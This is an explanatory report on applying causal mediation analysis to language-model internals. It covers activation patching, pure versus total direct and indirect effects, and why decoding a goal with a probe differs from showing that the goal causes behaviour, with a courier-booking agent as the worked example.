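# Direct and indirect effects in causal mediation analysis of model behavior

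## Background: causing an outcome, guiding it, and intervening on a network

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, trace the idea back to at least 1934 and credit a 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny with popularizing it in the social sciences. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to measure how much individual neurons and other small parts of a language model affect its output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that work with bringing causal methods to a wider group of researchers.

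Causal mediation analysis can target a goal representation, which is an internal state that varies with what the system is set to bring about and that may drive its output. If changing that state changes the output, the state is a cause of the output. Whether it also guides the output is a separate question, which philosophers first raised about human beings.

### The climber

The standard example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's essay *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The wish and the knowledge so unnerve him that his hands loosen. His wish has caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally and may never have chosen to.

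The climber's case is awkward for the causal theory of action, which says that an event is an action if a suitable mental state of the agent causes it. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, describes this theory as the most widely accepted account of action. The loosening of the climber's grip meets the condition but still looks like something that happened to him. Philosophers call such a causal chain deviant because it starts from the right state and ends in the right result, but the state does not bring about the result in the right way. Davidson himself used the phrase "in the right way" and despaired of spelling it out.

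In the same essay, Davidson gives an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman did act, and the causal chain deviated only after he fired. The climber's chain deviates earlier, between his mind and his hands, so according to Geert Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, he performs no action at all. For a language model, the counterpart of the pigs would be an accident in the world after the model has produced its text. The counterpart of the climber's case would lie inside the network, between the goal representation and the output, which is the part a researcher can investigate by changing internal states.

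Davidson thought that adding a link to the causal chain would not solve the problem of the climber. Suppose we require that the climber's wish to be rid of the man first produce a wish to loosen his hold, and that this second wish cause the loosening. We would still have to explain how the first wish produced the second and how the second moved his hands, because nerves could have been responsible for either step. The same problem arises in networks. If a researcher finds a state that looks like a plan between the goal representation and the output, it is still open how the goal produced the plan and how the plan produced the output.

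Keil defends Davidson's pessimism by comparing deviant causal chains to a drug's side effects. No physical property separates side effects from the drug's other effects; they are just the ones nobody wanted. Keil argues that deviant chains have no distinguishing physical property either, so a neurophysiologist who examined the climber's nerves would find nothing that marked the chain as deviant. Similarly, every route through a network consists of the same few kinds of arithmetic, so a useful distinction has to concern what a stretch of processing accomplishes. Philosophers have made several proposals about what guidance requires, and these are easier to judge when applied to experimental evidence.

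### Steering and side channels

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies Davidson's thinking to language models. It distinguishes a reason that merely rationalizes an action from the reason for which someone acts, and calls for causal evidence that an objective "actually organizes" a model's behavior. It also considers whether the objective belongs to the model itself, which none of its experiments could establish. That question is separate from whether the objective guides the output, because a goal that a user typed into the prompt can guide the output, or fail to, just as well as one that came from training.

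We will say that a goal representation in a network *steers the computation* when it influences the output through processing that selects what would serve the goal in the circumstances. A *side channel* is a route by which the representation changes the output without that selection.

To illustrate steering, suppose a model receives a prompt about two couriers. Alder charges 4 euros and takes five days, while Birch charges 9 euros and takes one day. The prompt ends with what the customer wants, either the cheapest delivery or the fastest, and the model must name a courier. The state for "cheapest" makes later parts of the network retrieve the two prices and not the delivery times. Other parts compare the prices and give the higher score to the name next to the lower one.

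A second example network has a side channel. In its training text, the word "cheapest" often appeared near the name Alder, and "fastest" near Birch. The state for "cheapest" raises the score of "Alder" directly, without any part of the network comparing prices.

On the prompt above, both networks give the same correct answers. If Birch cuts its price to 3 euros and the prompt asks for the cheapest delivery, the steering network switches to Birch, while the other still answers Alder. Real networks may well be messier. Both routes can run at once, each supplying part of the score, and a network might compare prices properly for two couriers but rely on a familiar name when there are ten. Mediation analysis is a way to measure how much of the influence takes each route.

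### The parts of a transformer

The models in this report are transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The activation of a part of the network is the numbers it computes on a given input.

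Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the vectors at its own and earlier positions and writing to its own position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that a head's work separates into two independent parts, which positions it reads from and what it carries over from them. The MLP layer works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. In the courier example, heads would have to bring the prices to the position where the answer appears, since an MLP layer cannot read from other positions.

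Heads and MLP layers do not hand their results to one another in a line. They add them to a running sum at each token position, the residual stream, which every later layer reads and adds to. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes this as an equation, which in plain symbols is

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + m(ℓ, t) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, m is the output of the MLP layer, and a is the output of attention head j. Because layers only add, whatever an early head writes stays in the stream until a later part cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A goal representation written at layer 10 can therefore reach layer 40 without any layer in between having touched it. It also means that there is always a way around any part a researcher chooses to study, and Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*,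 trace several difficulties of measurement to this fact.

After the last layer, a fixed linear map called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens. For any two tokens that total is the same, so it cancels when one compares them:

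log p(Paris) − log p(Rome) = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

The right-hand side is the logit difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this identity to justify the logit difference as a measure of a model's output. A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", regardless of the probabilities of other words. The probability of "Paris" alone is harder to interpret, because it may rise when the model gives more probability to city names in general, even if the ratio between "Paris" and "Rome" stays the same.

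A goal representation can affect the logits directly, by passing along the residual stream to the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLP layers compute. The unembedding does not compare prices or take circumstances into account, so the direct route cannot involve any selection after the goal representation. An indirect route does not necessarily involve steering, because an MLP layer in the side-channel network could just as easily turn "cheapest" into "Alder".

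### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph represents variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows, with no chain of arrows leading from a variable back to itself. A node on a path from a cause to an outcome is a mediator. In the courier example, arrows would run from the customer's request to the goal representation, from there to the comparison of prices, and from the comparison to the answer. The prices would also have an arrow into the comparison. A side channel would be an arrow from the goal representation to the answer that bypasses the comparison.

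Researchers who study people draw such graphs from what they know or assume about the world, and may leave out something important. A neural network requires less guessing because the program that runs it specifies every step. Mueller and colleagues treat the whole computation as the full causal graph from input to output. That graph is far too large to read, so researchers group many numbers into one node, such as the output of a head or the residual stream at one position. A poor choice of grouping can hide a causal path.

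An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally determine it. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) illustrates the difference with a joke about a sprinter who notices that only fast runners win gold medals and decides to wear one to run faster. Interpretability researchers can make a similar mistake. A simple classifier may be able to tell from a model's activations whether the prompt asked for the cheapest courier or the fastest. This shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network might not use it. Mueller and colleagues note that studies of this type often did not check their claims causally.

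The check requires a counterfactual run, in which the researcher reruns the same network with one change, either to the input or to an internal value, and lets the network recompute everything that depends on that change.

### Patching

Patching is the most common way to make such a run. The researcher runs the model on one input while replacing an activation with its value from a run on another input. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) call it a central experimental tool of the field and say its uses range from locating stored facts to tracing bias.

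Lincroft and colleagues explain the procedure with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to see the normal answer. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the answer doesn't change, the information that matters was somewhere else.

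In a demonstration with a slightly longer Colosseum prompt, copying in the layer 20 state from the position of the token "Tower" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Applying the unembedding directly to that copied state, as if layer 20 were the last, ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. This is a rough way to read a vector, but it suggests that the copied state did not hold a finished answer and that later layers still had to process it.

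The second prompt determines which property the experiment tests. An activation in the middle of the Colosseum prompt reflects several properties, including that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and which landmark it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how to vary one of them at a time. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, and using "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the particular landmark. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" identifies the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Ablation, an older technique that sets an activation to zero, cannot isolate one property because it removes them all at once.

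*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces a patching experiment to four choices: the two inputs, the internal site, and the number that measures the result. In the landmark example, a natural measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". With hypothetical figures, this difference might be −4 on the Colosseum prompt, +5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and +2 in the patched run. The patched value usually falls between the other two, though it can overshoot.

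### Running the same case again

In a clinical trial, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other. Randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, which lets researchers estimate the drug's average effect, but it is not enough to show how much of an effect passes through a mediator. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary student, Bo, who would score 9 on college readiness after a preparation program and 4 without it. Suppose the program works partly by making students more self-aware. Measuring that part for Bo would require the score Bo would get after taking the program but with the self-awareness Bo would have had without it. Nguyen and colleagues set this score at 7 in their example, but no trial can produce that combination. Even to estimate the average of such scores, researchers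 must rely on assumptions, for example that they have measured everything that affects both self-awareness and readiness.

In a network, the in-between world is the third run. The network's weights stay the same and nothing carries over between runs. The logits are also computed before a token is randomly sampled, so the same prompt gives the same logits apart from tiny rounding differences. The researcher can therefore keep the prompt and weights fixed, change one activation, and measure the outcome that Nguyen and colleagues had to imagine.

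Patching solves the problem of the missing observation but has other problems. A patched run combines states from two prompts, and perhaps no real prompt would produce that combination. The effect of a patch may also depend on the state of the rest of the network. Kadu and colleagues ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed, and patching one place at a time generally cannot answer that.

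A successful patch also doesn't show which route the effect takes through the network. In both of the invented networks, copying the state for "fastest" into a run that asked for the cheapest courier changes the answer from Alder to Birch at the original prices. The experiment correctly identifies the goal representation as a cause in both. To tell the networks apart, the experimenter needs prompts on which comparing the prices and following the old association would give different answers, and a way to trace the change through the intermediate parts of the network to the output.

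## Choosing the goal contrast, the candidate representation and the outcome

To split a goal's influence into direct and indirect effects, an experimenter has to make several choices before patching, and each affects what the estimates mean.

### Two inputs that differ in the goal

If the two inputs differ in length or topic as well as in the goal, the effect of a patch may come from any of these differences.

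Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, built a closely controlled contrast for OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Their ten simulated tasks share one scene, so only the instruction determines the goal. For each comparison, they kept the camera image fixed and chose two instructions with the same number of tokens, so every position in one run matched a position in the other.

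A copied state may carry the words of the instruction rather than the goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* addresses this by also varying something the goal should not depend on, such as the programming language. One prompt might ask for C++ code that checks whether a word is a palindrome, and the other for Python code that checks for repeated letters. The researchers searched for attention heads whose outputs, when copied from the first prompt to the second, made the model start a palindrome check in Python. Heads that only carried the tokens of the C++ answer would have scored badly.

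The goal also has to vary independently of the answer. If Alder were the right answer to every "cheapest" prompt in the courier example, a state that represented "Alder" would look like one that represented "cheapest". Swapping the prices in half of the prompts removes that link. Putting the request after the price list also helps, because no head at the price list can then attend to the request, so the states there are identical in both runs.

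Finally, the two inputs must lead to different behavior before any patch. Srivastava and Aqlan also gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The model carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and completed no task in the other 25. On matched cases, adding the negation did not detectably change how often the model did the task. Such a contrast gives mediation analysis no effect to divide into direct and indirect parts, unless effects along two routes cancel each other.

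### Why decoding a goal is not enough

Researchers often look for a candidate representation with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and never reach later computation. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its intended target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical categories that relies on recognizing particular words. A goal probe might similarly recognize the word "cheapest", or the answer the model is about to give.

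In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had just answered incorrectly. In those trials, the correct answer was present in that layer but did not determine the output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe relies on with what the model relies on. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and applied an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many learned features, to rank features by their importance to the probe and to the model's answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.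 Over five repetitions with resampled data, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the ranking of the three groups is better supported than the size of the differences between them.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means, such as interventions. A study of goals in a maze shows what decoding can and cannot establish.

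In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through small grid mazes one step at a time. The model received the whole maze as text, including its own position and the goal square. A probe on activations from the end of the prompt labeled about 70% of the squares correctly. It located the goal only roughly, but its best guess was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest mazes. Another decoder, using activations from after the model had reasoned, predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Slightly more were optimal on the real maze, so the decoded map is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model used.

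Some of the model's behavior did not serve the stated goal. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explained how keys work and told the model to collect one before opening a door.

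The study's evidence about internal representations comes mainly from decoding, but the researchers also tried patching in a preliminary experiment. They created pairs of mazes by moving the goal or the agent, and kept only pairs that had no optimal move in common and where the model chose well in both mazes. Patching a single layer changed the action in none of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it, but replacing every state at the maze's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other maze, so the result does not single out any representation. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

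### Mediator or treatment

After choosing a candidate representation, the experimenter has to decide where it goes in the causal graph. If it is the mediator, the treatment is the customer's request, and the experiment measures how much of the request's effect on the answer passes through that representation. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a central goal of this research is to find sets of neurons that completely mediate the effect of a change in the input.

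The goal representation can instead be the treatment. The experimenter keeps the prompt the same and switches the representation from "cheapest" to "fastest". The mediator is then a later part of the network, such as the states that hold the result of comparing prices. The experiment measures how much of the goal representation's effect passes through those states and how much takes other paths.

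Whether a goal representation steers the computation depends on what happens after it, so testing this requires using the representation as the treatment. If it were the mediator, the steering network and the side-channel network could both get a perfect score, because the whole effect of the request could pass through the representation in both.

Both designs include a run on the "cheapest" prompt with only the goal state for "fastest" patched in, which can cause confusion. If the request is the treatment, the resulting change in the answer is the request's pure indirect effect, meaning the change when only the mediator takes its new value. If the goal state is the treatment, the same change is the goal state's total effect. A researcher who reports an "indirect effect" therefore has to say what the treatment was.

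### What to patch

Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing units, since finer units leave more candidates to search. The whole residual stream at one layer and position is easy to patch, but copying it transfers everything stored there along with the goal. An attention head's output is narrower. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in a small GPT-2 model matched the effect of intervening on all of them in a test of gender bias. However, Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

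A direction is a pattern across many neurons. An experimenter can change a state along one direction and leave the rest unchanged, which may isolate the goal better than patching a head. Directions come either from labeled examples, as with a linear probe, or from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without labels. In both cases the experimenter depends on an extra tool, which may have found a direction for something other than the goal.

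The candidate representation can include several model components. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* treats the outputs of 122 attention heads, spread over layers 28 to 55 of a 64-layer model, as one goal representation.

The position of the candidate representation matters as much as its size. When Srivastava and Aqlan patched the instruction's tokens at layer 8 of OpenVLA, the scores for the first part of the robot's action moved 94% of the way toward the other task. Patching the last token of the prompt moved them only 4%. From layer 16 onward, patching the instruction's tokens moved the scores 18% of the way, and patching the last token moved them 77%. Testing only the instruction's tokens at layer 20 would therefore have missed most of the effect.

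### What to put in its place

Setting an activation to zero is simple, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Using the activation's average over many inputs avoids extreme values, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections: the average can put the model in a state it never normally enters, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may need. The paper uses averages anyway, because it was much harder for its circuits to pass a stricter test that used values drawn from real inputs.

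The choice of replacement activations can change a study's conclusion. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a published circuit, a set of model parts said to perform a task, by replacing the activations outside it. The circuit reproduced the full model's behavior less well when the replacements came from individual runs than when they were averages.

Averages are also a problem for goal representations because the average of the states for "cheapest" and "fastest" may represent neither goal. Patching it in would show what happens when the goal is missing or garbled. Mediation analysis is meant to measure the effect of switching to the other goal, so the patched value should come from a paired run with the same price list and the other request.

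The OpenVLA experiments suggest that the match matters in practice. Srivastava and Aqlan tried several vectors at layers 12 to 20, each averaged over other episodes, and none redirected the robot. Using values from a matched run at every action token redirected it in 7 of 18 runs at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24.

### How to score the result

The logit difference is a common outcome for a single choice between two answers. To compare prompts, researchers often rescale it:

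ρ = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

LD_base is the logit difference in the run that receives the patch, measured before patching, and LD_source is the logit difference in the run that supplies it. ρ is 0 if the patch left the logit difference unchanged and 1 if it reproduced the source run's value. In the landmark example, LD_base was −4, LD_source was +5 and the patched logit difference was +2, so ρ is 6/9, or about 0.67.

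A patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the two cities would bring the difference to 0 and score 4/9, or about 0.44. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise checking the two answers separately. They still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and accuracy doesn't change until an answer crosses a threshold.

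For an agent, measuring the outcome on one token is often not enough. Copying the matched state into the last prompt token of OpenVLA at layer 16 shifted the first number in the robot's action 95% of the way toward the other task. However, it shifted the other five numbers by at most 4% and redirected none of 18 complete runs. The later action tokens could still attend to the original instruction. Measuring only the first number would have made the patch look almost completely successful.

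Success rates come closer to what people care about, but they depend on the agent's ability as well as its goal. OpenVLA completed only 78% of ordinary tasks, so a patched robot that fails at the new task may have had the new goal but failed to carry it out. It helps to record which goal the agent pursued as well as whether it succeeded. Zero successes in 18 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

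### A state that is readable but hard to edit

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran GPT-OSS-20B in a similar maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its situation, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible situation. The belief-action gap is then

R = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

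Here a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over the four possible moves, g is the inferred value of the situation a move leads to, and E averages over the decoded belief. A gap of zero means no other move looked better given that belief.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded belief became less precise. Okcu and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, so part of the drop may come from a better-fitting model of the values. The gap also measures consistency, so it cannot show that the belief caused the move.

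To test causation, the researchers used the activations at the last 12 or so tokens of the model's reasoning. A readout from these activations predicted how decided the model was among the four moves, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. They then added a direction associated with a particular move to the same activations. Researchers call this kind of edit activation steering, though the term does not imply that the model pursues a goal. The edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the whole stretch of activations with one from a run that favored another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

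Okcu and colleagues leave open the possibility that the representation has a causal role. They tested only particular layers, directions and subspaces, and they knew of no steering direction that works on this model and could have served as a positive control, so the edits may have been poor. The edits also did not match the readout, because the correlation of 0.77 concerns how firmly the model had decided, while the edits tried to change which move it chose.

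The move itself could still change at that stage. When the researchers added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. When that probability was above 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time.

### A checklist for a booking agent

Suppose an agent books deliveries for a shop. It reads a list of couriers with prices and delivery times, then a customer's request, and writes a command that names one courier. An experimenter who wants to know whether the agent's goal representation affects its choice could fill in the checklist as follows.

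| Choice | Entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Goal contrast | "Send it the cheapest way" and "Send it the fastest way", placed after the courier list, with equal numbers of tokens |
| Circumstances | Alder is cheaper and slower on half of the lists, and Birch on the other half |
| Check before patching | The agent books the right courier for both requests on every list kept |
| Candidate | Residual stream at the last token of the request, at a layer that a probe suggested on separate prompts |
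| Role | Treatment, with the heads that bring prices and times to the answer position as the mediator |
| Replacement value | The state from a run with the same list and the other request, then from a paraphrase such as "Keep the cost down" |
| Main outcome | Logit for "Birch" minus logit for "Alder" where the name begins, with each logit also recorded separately |
| Second outcome | The courier in the finished command, counting switches to the intended courier apart from other changes |
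| Control | Extra lists on which one courier is both cheapest and fastest, where the patch should leave the booking unchanged |

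## Computing the total, direct and indirect effects

For the booking agent, the treatment is the goal state at the last token of the request, and the mediator is the set of heads that move prices and times to the answer position. Measuring how much of the goal state's effect passes through those heads requires runs that combine the goal state for one goal with the heads' outputs for the other. Researchers who study mediation in people have a notation for these mixed cases.

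### Outcomes that combine two goals

Let a = 0 stand for the baseline, in which the goal state is the one for "cheapest", and a = 1 for the treatment, in which the experimenter patches in the state for "fastest". M(a) is the mediator's value when the goal state is set by a and the network computes everything else as usual. Y(a) is the outcome of that run. Y(a, m) is the outcome when the experimenter also forces the mediator to the value m.

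Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the goal state is set to a and the mediator is set to the value it would have if the goal state were a′. If a and a′ are the same, setting the mediator changes nothing because it would have that value anyway, so Y(1, M(1)) = Y(1). If they differ, the network would not produce the combination by itself. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the goal state is the one for "fastest" but the heads still deliver what they delivered under "cheapest", presumably the prices.

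An effect is direct only relative to the chosen mediator. When the mediator is a set of attention heads, the direct effect of the goal state includes every route that avoids those heads, and some of these routes may run through other heads and MLP layers that nobody has examined.

### The four runs

Computing the total, direct and indirect effects takes four runs on each courier list, all with a prompt that asks for the cheapest delivery. It also takes an earlier run on the "fastest" prompt to supply the goal state.

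1. Run the prompt unchanged. Record the outcome and the heads' outputs, M(0).
2. Patch in the goal state for "fastest" and let everything after it recompute. Record the outcome and the heads' new outputs, M(1).
3. Leave the goal state alone and patch M(1) into the heads.
4. Patch in the goal state for "fastest" and hold the heads at M(0).

The values for M(1) should come from the second run. If they came from a run on the "fastest" prompt itself, the heads might also respond to other tokens of the request, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the effects of those tokens to the goal state.

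Suppose the four runs give these results on a list where Alder is cheaper and Birch is faster. The last column shows each outcome minus the baseline, so the baseline is 0.

| Run | Goal state | Heads | Outcome | Logit for "Birch" minus logit for "Alder" | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All baseline | cheapest | cheapest | Y(0) | −2 | 0 |
| Only the mediator switched | cheapest | fastest | Y(0, M(1)) | −1 | 1 |
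| All but the mediator switched | fastest | cheapest | Y(1, M(0)) | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| All switched | fastest | fastest | Y(1) | 2 | 4 |

Only the last run books Birch. Each partial switch moves the scores a little toward Birch and leaves the booking with Alder.

### From four outcomes to the effects

Each effect is a difference between two of the four outcomes.

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
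| Total effect | Y(1) − Y(0) | 4 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | 0.5 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | 3.5 |

Both indirect effects measure what happens when the heads switch from M(0) to M(1). They differ in what the rest of the network is doing at the time. With everything else at baseline the switch is worth 1, and with everything else at treatment it is worth 3.5. The gap between them is the interaction:

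interaction = [Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)] = 3.5 − 1 = 2.5

To see how the pieces add up, start from the total effect and insert Y(1, M(0)) once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

total effect = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)] + [Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))] = pure direct effect + total indirect effect

The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, so

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

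With the example's numbers, 4 = 0.5 + 1 + 2.5. The equation holds for any four numbers, however the network works.

One can also count the interaction as part of the direct effect. The total direct effect, Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)), is then the pure direct effect plus the interaction, which is 3 here. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) describe both ways to split a total effect into direct and indirect effects in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*. In the example, the two splits are 0.5 + 3.5 and 3 + 1. They agree only when the interaction is zero.

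An interaction of 2.5 could arise in the booking agent if a later MLP layer gives weight to delivery times only when the goal state for "fastest" has also reached it by another route. Either signal alone has little effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. A researcher who made only the third and fourth runs on such a network would conclude that the goal state had no effect.

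People often want a single figure for the share of the effect that goes through the mediator. In the booking example, dividing the pure indirect effect by the total effect gives 1/4, or 25%, which is the share the heads can produce on their own. Dividing the total indirect effect by the total effect gives 3.5/4, or 87.5%, which is the share that disappears without them. Both are valid, but a reader who sees only "share mediated" cannot tell which one the researcher computed.

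The pure share can also be larger than the total share. If either route alone can produce most of the effect, the four outcomes might be 0, 3, 3 and 4. The interaction is then −2, the pure share is 75% and the total share is 25%.

The direct and indirect shares of the total effect become meaningless when the two effects have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. If the direct effect were 3 and the indirect effect −2.5, with no interaction, the total effect would be 0.5 and the direct share 600%. Reporting all four outcomes avoids this problem and lets readers compute whichever share they want.

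### Pure, total and natural

The distinction between pure and total effects goes back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains their definition with the question of what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not go through high blood pressure. The pure direct effect compares smoking with not smoking while holding each person's blood pressure status at the value it would have had at baseline. Robins and Greenland also defined the total indirect effect.

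Pearl adopted the pure direct effect in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect. In one of his examples, about hiring discrimination, the direct effect of gender is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women but the men's qualifications stayed the same. The indirect effect is how much it would change if the men had the qualifications they would have had as women but employers still treated them as men. Both comparisons start from the same baseline, so Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect.

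Pearl's two natural effects therefore leave out the interaction, and in general they do not add up to the total effect. In the booking example they sum to 1.5, while the total effect is 4. Pearl proved that the total effect instead equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch. Starting from the all-switched run and putting only the heads back changes the outcome from 4 to 0.5, so the reverse indirect effect is −3.5. Subtracting this from the natural direct effect of 0.5 gives 4. In a linear system, the reverse indirect effect is the negative of the forward one, so the natural direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

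The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses these terms differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who follow his usage, note that he keeps Robins and Greenland's name "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity. He uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment switched on, which is the total indirect effect (3.5 in the example). A "natural indirect effect" reported in a paper on language models could therefore mean either 1 or 3.5 in this example, and readers can tell which only from the paper's formula.

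### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Interpretability researchers usually describe their two inputs as clean and corrupted. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behavior of interest, and the corrupted prompt is a variant on which it does not. They can then patch in two directions:

- *Corrupting*, or noising: run the clean input and replace the mediator with its value from the corrupted run.
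- *Restoring*, or denoising: run the corrupted input and replace the mediator with its value from the clean run.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that if the clean input is the treatment, corrupting gives the total indirect effect and restoring gives the pure indirect effect. In the booking example, if the run with the "fastest" state is the clean one, corrupting its heads lowers the outcome from 4 to 0.5, so the total indirect effect is 3.5. Restoring the heads in the "cheapest" run raises the outcome from 0 to 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1.

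The rescaled score ρ, which compares a patched run with the two unpatched ones, does not remove the difference between restoring and corrupting. Restoring gives (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.25 and corrupting gives (0.5 − 4)/(0 − 4) = 0.875, the same shares as before. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, corrupting is currently the default for measuring a component's importance, so many published scores include the interaction.

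Whether a given patch yields a pure or a total effect also depends on which input the researcher calls the treatment. A drug trial has an obvious baseline, the placebo, but there is no similar reason to choose "cheapest" over "fastest" as the baseline. If "fastest" is the baseline and "cheapest" the treatment, the same four outcomes give a total effect of −4, a pure indirect effect of −3.5 and a total indirect effect of −1. The pure and total shares are swapped, although the network and the runs are the same. The interaction is still 2.5, but it now has the opposite sign from the total effect. It is therefore safer, when contrasting two goals, to describe each result by what the experimenter did, for example "switching only the heads, from cheapest to fastest, added 1".

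### Holding the mediator at a chosen value

A simpler quantity, the controlled direct effect, fixes the mediator at the same value m in both runs:

controlled direct effect = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

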